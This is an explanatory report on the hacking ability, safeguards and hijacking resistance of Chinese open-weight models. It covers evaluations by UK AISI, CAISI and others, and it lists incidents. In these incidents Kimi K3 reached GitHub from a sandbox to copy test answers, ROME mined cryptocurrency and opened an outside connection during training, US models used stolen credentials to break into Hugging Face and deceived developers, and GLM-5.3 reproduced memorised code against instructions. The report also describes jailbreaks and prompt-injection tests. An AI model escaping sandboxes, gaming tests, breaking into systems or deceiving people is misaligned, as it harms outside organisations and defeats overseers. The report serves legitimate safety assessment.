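Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it more likely than keeping the model closed. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on how models behave, since downloading a model doesn't in itself change its tendencies. But when OpenAI found a problem with its long-running model, it could pause access, whereas Z.ai, which helped write the framework, can't do that for the copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines.

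## Government tests of hacking ability and safeguards

An agent that can repair software for hours might also be able to attack it for hours, and several governments now test Chinese models for this. UK AISI and the US institute CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, but far behind the leading US models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

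### Writing exploits for a browser engine

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the agent gets an unpatched version of V8 and the patch, and has up to 300 messages to write an exploit. The benchmark runs the exploit and checks for 16 abilities, which range from reaching the flawed code and crashing V8 to making V8 run any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of these abilities that the model achieves across all 41 flaws. Because the agent gets the patch, the test measures skill at exploiting a known flaw, not at finding one.

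On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 didn't achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, and the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20. Zero successes in 41 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Code execution lets an attacker take over a program, so the gap in usable exploits is wider than the gap in scores. A skilled person might be able to finish one of K3's partial exploits, but ExploitBench doesn't measure how much K3 would help with that.

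The institutes switched off the US companies' filters to measure the models' full ability. The scores therefore compare the models' skill, but they overstate what an attacker gains by renting a US model, because the attacker would also have to get past the filters.

The institutes could run only a small selection of tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

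### Attacking a simulated network

The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

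K3 completed the whole chain in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best US models. If every step were equally hard, those results would imply a 93% chance of completing each step for K3 and 98% to 99% for the US models. With only ten attempts, though, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders or defensive tools, the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access and told it to attack. An agent that succeeds one time in ten in the simulation has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, but on a real network the first few failures could alert someone.

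The security research firm Irregular tested its own copy of K3 on longer attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's CyScenarioBench scenarios, in which the agent must work through several connected systems. GLM-5.2 often finished the early stages but never solved a scenario. K3 was better at keeping track of what it had gained, reading the results of its tools correctly and recovering when an approach failed. Irregular describes this improvement without giving scores, so its size is unclear.

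Long coding tasks require these same skills, which supports the premise that progress in one area carries over to the other. Reliability seems to have been a bigger obstacle for K3 than knowledge of security. Irregular attributes most of the remaining gap between K3 and US models to how dependably each keeps a long operation going. K3 made some progress on FrontierCyber, a set of open-ended searches for flaws in real software, but solved none of them.

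### A lag of four to seven months

Before K3's weights came out, UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older US models on The Last Ones and on 70 short tasks. The easiest short tasks need only a technical background, and the hardest eight need ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The table shows which US models the Chinese models matched and how much older those US models were.

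| Model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months |

This is the source of UK AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking. In UK AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The newer range describes the best open model at the time. V4 Pro trailed by more than seven months on the simulated network, because it did worse than a seven-month-old US model that was itself behind the leaders.

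GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the simulated network until about step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to sustain a long plan. The institute puts less weight on the network results than on the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

Lower prices partly offset the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts help only if some get past the step that stops the others, and a model that lacks a necessary skill will usually fail at the same step.

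UK AISI warned that it couldn't tell from its estimate whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 in August provided a partial answer.

### GLM-5.3 and the effect of the harness

In early October, after testing GLM-5.2, Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where the model averaged 0.61 out of 16 points, surprisingly far below GLM-5.2's 2.80 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026).

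Records of the attempts showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it wrote there didn't count toward its score. The institute changed three settings that affected how the harness handled the model's reasoning, including whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it can't say which one mattered most.

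Judged by the first run alone, Z.ai's newer model would have seemed worse at hacking than its older one. Testers could make the same mistake with K3, since Moonshot warns that K3 becomes unstable when a harness doesn't return all of the model's reasoning to it. A low score for a Chinese model is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, unless the tester has checked the records. CAISI kept GLM-5.2's reasoning in the conversation, and its score for that model is almost the same as Japan's corrected one.

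The table gives the published ExploitBench results as percentages of the 16 points.

| Model | Score | Tester and date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI, July |
| | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI, July |
| | 21.0% | Japan's institute, October |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI, July |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI, July |
| | 32.6% | Japan's institute, October |
| GLM-5.3 | 52.1% | Japan's institute, October |
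| | about 54% | Z.ai, by October |
| | about 61% | CAISI, by October, best of three attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI, July |
| Leading US models | 76.2% | UK AISI and CAISI, July |

GLM-5.3 achieved code execution on seven of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test. The whole test would have cost about $679 at Z.ai's prices, or roughly $97 per successful exploit. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and its own Mythos Preview 410 times each on the same benchmark. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic sells a competing model and has an interest in stricter rules for open ones, but GLM-5.3 also scored close to Mythos Preview in the two governments' tests.

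CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading US systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That fits the gap between the releases of Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 in August. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which uses different tests, put the lag at six to seven months. By CAISI's estimate, Z.ai had caught up with the jump that US models made in April, but by Epoch AI's it had only reached the level of US models from shortly before that jump.

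All of ExploitBench's flaws were public before the tests, so a model may have learned about them in training. Irregular found signs of this when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some runs it supplied an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on remembered code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced such code even when the firm explicitly told it not to.

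Memorization can't explain all the results, because Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in network devices. Skilled people directed that work. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40. This shortens the time between a software maker publishing a fix and an exploit appearing.

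Z.ai makes larger claims about GLM-5.3's ability to find software flaws than about its ability to exploit them. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company placed the model ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on real security problems, but behind Western models on other security tests. Z.ai also says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Models produce false positives, so the software's maintainers need to confirm the count.

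GLM-5.3 was further behind the leading models on complete attacks. It finished three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had finished nine out of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the harder US tests

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, its October model, worse at hacking by leaving security-related material out of its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than K3, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but didn't stop it. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores, and no independent hacking test of K3.1 Pro appears to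 be public.

The network used to test K3 is now too easy for the leading US models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger protections and no planted attack route. The two OpenAI models named in the title took over this network in every attempt they completed, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster of the two, typically needed 15.4 hours and $168.

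UK AISI ran these models with their safeguards off too. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, one important Windows defence was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The institute has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so its results don't show how far Chinese models lag on a well-protected network. K3's one success in ten on the easier network suggests that they would do poorly, though K3 is no longer Moonshot's best model.

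### Refusing a question and doing the task

For its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the model's safeguards as well as its hacking ability. It sent the model 30 requests for help with attacks, all clearly malicious or unauthorised, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and kept the one that worked best. Even with that jailbreak, the model refused most requests, and its answers tended to be less detailed than without it.

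CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it completed before it refused to continue. It never refused, so no jailbreak was necessary, although a working exploit is more useful to an attacker than most answers to the 30 questions.

The wording of the requests explains part of this. Each of the 30 questions stated a harmful purpose, while an ExploitBench task supplies a program, a patch and a technical goal. A security engineer assessing how serious a flaw is might give an agent the same materials and goal, so a model that has learned to refuse requests that sound malicious has little reason to refuse the task.

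The rest of the work looks harmless too. The agent compiles a program, runs it, reads the error and changes a script, much as it did when it reproduced the crash in the spreadsheet library. A safeguard that checks each step separately would block almost nothing. Training may also play a part, because reinforcement learning rewards coding agents for finishing their tasks, and a model trained to refuse mainly on single questions may have had little practice at stopping halfway through a job. CAISI measured only whether GLM-5.2 refused, so its results can't confirm this.

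A model that refused none of ten tasks could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 26%, but other tests suggest the rate is low. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused some of UK AISI's short tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but the testers got it to comply by retrying a few times. A model that randomly refuses half the time would refuse four attempts in a row only about 6% of the time.

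In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters but left the US models' filters on for the safeguard tests. That is a fair comparison for someone choosing between a downloaded model and a US company's service. It doesn't show whether Z.ai trains its models to refuse less than US labs do, because some of the US models' refusals may have come from the filters. It is also weak evidence about Z.ai's own service, where the company could add filters. CAISI notes that tests through such services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

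A downloaded copy is also at least as easy to misuse as these results suggest, because CAISI used only prompts and left the weights unchanged. Anthropic altered the weights of GLM-5.3 and found that this weakened its refusals but preserved most of its other abilities.

Z.ai knew before launch that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than its predecessor. It delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated cases but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor, and its tests again compared a bare model with a protected service, but the result is consistent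 with Irregular's 13 scenarios without a refusal.

### Resistance to hijacking

CAISI first published hijacking results for Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents using the leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the US models answered 8%.

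The announcement was openly political, with the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 nine months later was more favourable, which makes it harder to dismiss the institute's results as propaganda.

For the newer tests, CAISI built HijackEval, a private benchmark that puts the agent in a simulated office. CAISI gives the agent an ordinary task involving emails, calendar events and documents, and hides an attacker's instructions in that material. For each of the 12 combinations of four attacker goals and three hiding places, CAISI tries 31 published attacks on practice cases, picks the one that works best against the model, and uses it on new cases. The score is the share of new cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

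No published attack hijacked GLM-5.2 in the new cases. This offers limited reassurance, because a developer can train a model to ignore attacks that are already public, and a real attacker would adjust the instructions until something worked. CAISI makes this point in its account of the contest in which people hijacked all 13 leading models.

CAISI therefore also used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, which included Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the closed US models. The test covered only one attacker goal and one hiding place for the attack, with five runs per model, so the ranking could change with a different goal. The US models again had their companies' filters on, which may explain some of their advantage.

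GLM-5.2's results show that an open-weight Chinese model can resist the attacks a careless attacker would try first. They aren't evidence that DeepSeek's models have improved since 2025, because GLM-5.2 comes from another company and was evaluated on a different version of the test. Z.ai had published no hijacking results of its own for GLM-5.2, so customers had only CAISI's figures.

Unlike the agent in CAISI's office test, a coding agent reads bug reports, error messages and other people's packages. Much of this text gives legitimate instructions, such as how to install a library or run its tests, so a planted command may be harder to recognise there than in a calendar invitation. Companies that plan to let GLM-5.2 work on their code would need to test it on this kind of material, with the permissions they intend to give it.

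## Adoption and incidents

The harm a weakly protected agent does depends partly on how many people run it. Chinese models lead US models in a public count of downloads and in a public count of traffic on a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Neither count shows how many programmers use Chinese models.

### Downloads of open weights

Most developers of open models publish them on Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. Chinese models passed US ones in downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for US models and 163 million for European ones.

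A download in this count is any request for a model's files. A test system that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches Kimi K3 once and serves it to 10,000 programmers may add only one. The count therefore favours small models that automated systems fetch often. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far smaller than K3 or GLM-5.2.

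Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or about 82%. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as six developers combined, including Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI. Large Chinese models did less well. Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with a baseline for its size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times their baseline downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. These figures predate most of the Chinese coding models of 2026.

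Modified versions of a model are better evidence of use than downloads are, because someone has to train and upload each one. In February 2026, 70% of new modified versions were based on a Chinese model, nearly always Qwen.

Research papers also show which models people deliberately choose. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Chinese model families account for 60.5% of open-weight use in papers that rely on a single family. But researchers often need a model they can inspect and alter, which matters less to a programmer who wants a bug fixed, so the result can't be applied to coding.

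### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to models from many companies through one service. News reports often quote its data as market shares, but the figures measure different things:

| Period | Chinese share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, average | 13% | All tokens |
| January 2026 | 72.7% | Tokens handled by the ten most used open models |
| 5–11 October 2026 | 48% | Requests |
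| 16–22 November 2026 | 53% | All tokens, counting only Chinese models in the top nine |
| 23–29 November 2026 | 66% | All tokens, counting only Chinese models in the top nine |

The 2025 average comes from ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). The January figure, from Lambert and Brand, leaves out closed models, including all of Anthropic's, so the difference between 72.7% and 48% doesn't show a decline. In October, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3% of requests, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

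Usage shares can also differ depending on whether they are based on requests or tokens. A short question to a chatbot is one request of perhaps a hundred tokens, while each request from a coding agent late in a long run may resend 100,000 tokens of earlier work. Token counts therefore give agents much more weight. They also raise the share of models that need more tokens to finish a job, as Chinese models often do, so Chinese models' share of completed work is probably lower than their share of tokens.

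The November percentages are calculated from totals in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). In the last week of November, Chinese models in the top nine handled 165.9 trillion tokens and US ones 13.9 trillion, which etnet reports as a ratio of 11.9 to 1. Models outside the top nine handled another 72 trillion tokens. If all of those models were American, the ratio would be only about 1.9 to 1, so Chinese models lead on OpenRouter, but by an uncertain margin.

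The lead also depends heavily on one model. The version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash released on 17 October handled 100 trillion tokens that week, 40% of the platform's total, up from 65 trillion a week earlier. That increase accounts for almost two-thirds of the growth in Chinese traffic between the two weeks.

Price is an obvious reason for DeepSeek's popularity. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that it charges as little as $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The ranking looks very different when measured by spending instead of tokens. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but received roughly half of the spending, so its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else on the platform. Developers may be sending routine work to cheap models and keeping expensive ones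 for jobs where mistakes matter more.

OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the market. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data leave out the developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. The data wouldn't include a subscription to a coding tool sold by Z.ai or Anthropic, a Western product whose maker hosts Chinese weights itself, or the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

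Even so, the volumes are large enough for rare failures to matter. If each agent run used 10 million tokens, 100 trillion tokens a week would cover 10 million runs, and a failure that occurred once per million runs would happen ten times a week. This is only an illustration, because much of DeepSeek's traffic isn't from agents. But the best-documented incidents come from training and testing, where someone was keeping records, not from everyday use.

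### Kimi K3 and the test answers

On 6 August 2026, the US start-up Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had cheated on a cybersecurity test. Frontier was measuring how well K3 could defend computer systems, using a sandbox it believed had no internet access. K3 found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's public files and searched them for the answers instead of solving the tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). It didn't attack any outside system.

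Frontier tested K3 in a sandbox built with Inspect, a free toolkit that UK AISI publishes. Several news reports gave the mistaken impression that K3 had broken out of a British government facility. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, for example, describes the sandbox as UK AISI's.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged to WIRED that the sandbox had a leak, but stressed the model's behaviour, saying that K3's willingness to use the leak suggested a lack of internal guardrails. He told Bloomberg that this made K3 "a very good hacking model." UK AISI stressed the set-up. It called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that anyone who uses Inspect is responsible for configuring it. Frontier says it never meant to leave the connection open.

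UK AISI and Frontier can both be right, because UK AISI was explaining why the connection existed and Frontier was explaining why the model used it. But to show that K3 lacks guardrails its rivals have, Frontier would have to test other models in the same sandbox. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that Frontier's own researchers expected other models with similar access would probably take the same shortcut. The seriousness of K3's behaviour also depends on its instructions. If Frontier had told it to work without outside help, downloading the answers was a clear breach. If the instructions didn't mention outside sources, K3's behaviour was closer to exploiting a gap in the rules.

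Singer's remark about hacking goes further than the evidence supports. Copying public files takes little skill, and UK AISI and CAISI had found K3 far behind the leading US models at writing exploits.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next also looked up existing fixes on GitHub during training. It is unknown whether Moonshot's training encouraged such shortcuts in K3, and the company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

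Whichever side is right, the incident matters to anyone reading benchmark scores, because Frontier could have mistaken the copied answers for skill if it had looked only at the final answers. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Frontier advises other testers to block network access by default, allow only the connections a test needs, and check what the model did as well as what it submitted.

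### What ROME did during training

A stranger case had come from a Chinese team eight months earlier. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding agent that Alibaba-affiliated researchers built on a Qwen3 model and trained on more than a million recorded attempts. Most of the paper is about training methods, but one section explains why the team decided it needed safety data.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was aimed at the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was calling tools and running code. According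 to the logs, the agent started these actions itself.

In one episode, ROME opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. It also used some of its assigned GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do either, and neither was necessary for the task.

The researchers call these actions side effects of reinforcement learning on an agent that uses tools. That explains why training might fail to remove the behaviour, but not where it came from. Mining doesn't help an agent pass a software test, but training can reinforce it along with everything else in a successful attempt, as with the useless file openings in the spreadsheet example. The model could have picked up the idea from text about mining in its training data. Or some of the public code used to build the tasks may have contained a mining program, which the agent ran without any aim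 of its own. In the team's description of the logs, the agent took the initiative, which is evidence against this second explanation.

The team reported the incident itself and didn't say how many runs were affected. Its account is still fairly credible, because the researchers had little to gain from reporting that their agent had misused company servers. They concluded that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability," and began training on examples in which an agent encounters a hazard during ordinary work and handles it safely.

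ROME wasn't an especially capable model. The team reports scores of 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 24.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. An agent doesn't need to be close to the frontier to act well outside its instructions. The team discovered the behavior because it had a commercial firewall and could match the firewall's alerts to individual attempts. A small company running a downloaded model on rented GPUs might see no sign of such behavior except a higher bill.

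### Misuse by attackers

In the Kimi K3 and ROME cases, nobody had asked for the unwanted actions. Deliberate misuse of open models is harder to document because the developer has no records of what a downloaded copy does. Investigators depend on evidence the attacker leaves behind, such as a model's name in a script.

According to *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026), the security research group Unit 42 documented attackers who chose DeepSeek because its safeguards were the weakest. The article gives no date, victim or evidence for the attackers' motive, and it seems to be machine-written, so the claim needs checking against Unit 42's own work.

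Evidence is better on the supply of models that attackers could use. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examines open models that people have altered to remove refusals and then published. Of these, 57% derive from Western models, 38% from Chinese models, and the rest from models of other or unidentifiable origin. Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese group, or about 30% of the total.

These shares don't suggest that the people who strip models prefer Chinese ones. Since mid-2025, models of Chinese origin have made up 43% to 55% of new Hugging Face repositories each quarter, more than their 38% share of stripped models. The comparison is rough, because the 38% may include older models from the years when Western ones dominated. The paper concludes that people choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used, and it finds that the same accounts republish both Western and Chinese models.

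People also use stripped versions for purposes other than crime, such as fiction and security research. The number of these versions shows how easily someone could obtain a model that won't refuse, but not how many attacks involved one.

### Incidents at US labs

The US incidents of summer 2026 had more serious effects. In July, OpenAI gave some of its unreleased models a hacking challenge. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models left their test environment and used stolen credentials and other methods to get into part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find the answers. K3 had also searched for answers, but in public files.

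Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, confirmed the attack on his company and said that it had seen nothing like it before. His response makes it hard to believe the few sceptics who, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), dismissed OpenAI's account as a scare story.

Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. UK AISI disclosed another case from July, when it tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to give the agents the same resources as a real attacker. Callahan's article says that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created fake online identities and tried to persuade real developers to approve malicious code, but that no harm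 resulted.

The case most like Frontier's involved Irregular, the firm that also tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. OpenAI says Irregular meant to run its tests of OpenAI's models offline, but a configuration mistake gave the models access to the public internet.

| Disclosed | Model | Effect | Disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | ROME | Mined cryptocurrency and opened an outside connection from training servers | Its developers |
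| July 2026 | OpenAI models before release | Entered part of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Anthropic models | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Anthropic |
| By 7 August 2026 | Meta model | Broke into an outside organisation's systems | Meta |
| By 4 August 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Tried to deceive real developers | UK AISI |
| 2026 | OpenAI models | Reached the internet during tests meant to be offline | OpenAI |
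| 6 August 2026 | Kimi K3 | Obtained the answers to a test | Frontier Security |

The Next Web reports that the US models were either unreleased or running with protections that testers had lowered, whereas K3 was the version anyone could download. Frontier therefore considers K3's milder behaviour more worrying. The concern about exposure is fair, since K3 could also do on a customer's network whatever it did in the sandbox. But customers don't get the US models in the form that was tested, so the table can't show which companies' products behave worse in ordinary use.

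### Why fewer Chinese cases are public

The number of published incidents depends on at least four things: how many risky runs a lab makes, how often the agent misbehaves, how often someone notices, and how often the lab tells the public. Multiplying them gives the expected number of reports.

Suppose two labs have agents that misbehave once in every 1,000 risky runs. The first lab makes 10,000 such runs, notices half of the incidents and publishes all the ones it notices, which gives five reports on average. The second makes 5,000 runs, notices a fifth of the incidents and publishes a quarter of those, which gives an average of 0.25 reports. Most observers would think the second lab's agents were safer.

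Chinese labs could have had fewer incidents because they ran fewer dangerous tests. All the US cases in the table happened during tests, many of them designed to measure how well a model can attack computer systems. A lab that rarely runs such tests has fewer chances for this kind of accident, but it also learns less about what its models might do after release.

Weaker hacking skills are a good explanation for why the Chinese cases had milder effects, but not for why there were so few of them. Unwanted behaviour that requires little skill, like K3's download or ROME's mining, should be at least as common in weaker models.

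Chinese cases also seem less likely to become public. ROME's actions appeared in the middle of a technical paper about training, and a US start-up reported K3's. The victim in OpenAI's incident was outside the company and could have announced the attack even if OpenAI had not. ROME mainly affected its own developers' servers, so outsiders would probably never have heard of its actions without the paper. Legal duties to report incidents may also differ between countries.

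Most of the US disclosures came within a few weeks of OpenAI's announcement, perhaps because it prompted other companies to search their own records. If so, some of those events would have stayed unknown without the announcement, and Chinese labs' records could contain similar ones.

Outsiders can check this more easily for open models than for closed ones. They can run K3 or GLM-5.3 in a monitored sandbox without asking the developer, and compare its behaviour with that of US models given the same instructions and network access. UK AISI is already changing its tests in ways that would help. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute is restricting when agents can use the internet and adding live monitoring to stop harmful actions before they affect anyone outside the test.

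## What the labs and the Chinese government do about safety

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published detailed coding results and placed the model between two versions of Claude Opus. CAISI reported that the company had published no results on hacking ability, agent security (which includes resistance to hijacking) or safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but customers deciding whether to let GLM-5.2 work on their code couldn't have used the results.

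### What the labs publish

The safety practices of Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are easier to judge one at a time, because a lab can be weak on one and reasonable on another.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish the weights of a model that is better at hacking than the best existing model. This limit is loose because it rises whenever a US lab produces a stronger closed model. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. It later helped Concordia AI write a risk framework for open-weight models. Such a framework is most useful when the lab also reports how well its own models meet it.

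Z.ai and Moonshot have begun to publish tests of dangerous abilities. In August, Z.ai released hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and delayed the weights for further safety work. Moonshot's table of results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which IT之家 reproduces, has 47 rows. Three are hacking tests, and none is labelled as a test of refusals or hijacking. A high hacking score also advertises a model's coding skill, so labs have a reason to publish it that they don't have for refusal rates.

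DeepSeek did publish safeguard results for an older model, R1. The version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 included a safety report that tested how the model responded to harmful requests and jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and much better with the filters used in the company's service, which downloaded copies lack.

Outsiders have tested several Chinese models, but not always early enough to affect the release of the weights. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 after Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July and before it was due to publish the weights on 27 July, so a worrying result could still have delayed publication. It is unclear whether Moonshot helped to arrange the tests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using downloaded weights, which were already public and could no longer be withheld. In the autumn, it became common for labs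 to launch a model before publishing its weights. This gives outsiders time to test the model before publication, though that may not be why the labs wait.

Little is on record about incidents. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba disclosed ROME's actions themselves, but a US company, not Moonshot, disclosed K3's search for test answers.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's filtering for K3.1 Pro is the most specific of these measures. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company found hacking material in its mid-training text and in its reinforcement-learning environments, which included vulnerability research tasks. Labs build much of this training material from public code, where developers constantly report and repair security flaws, so some hacking material will get in unless a lab looks for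 it.

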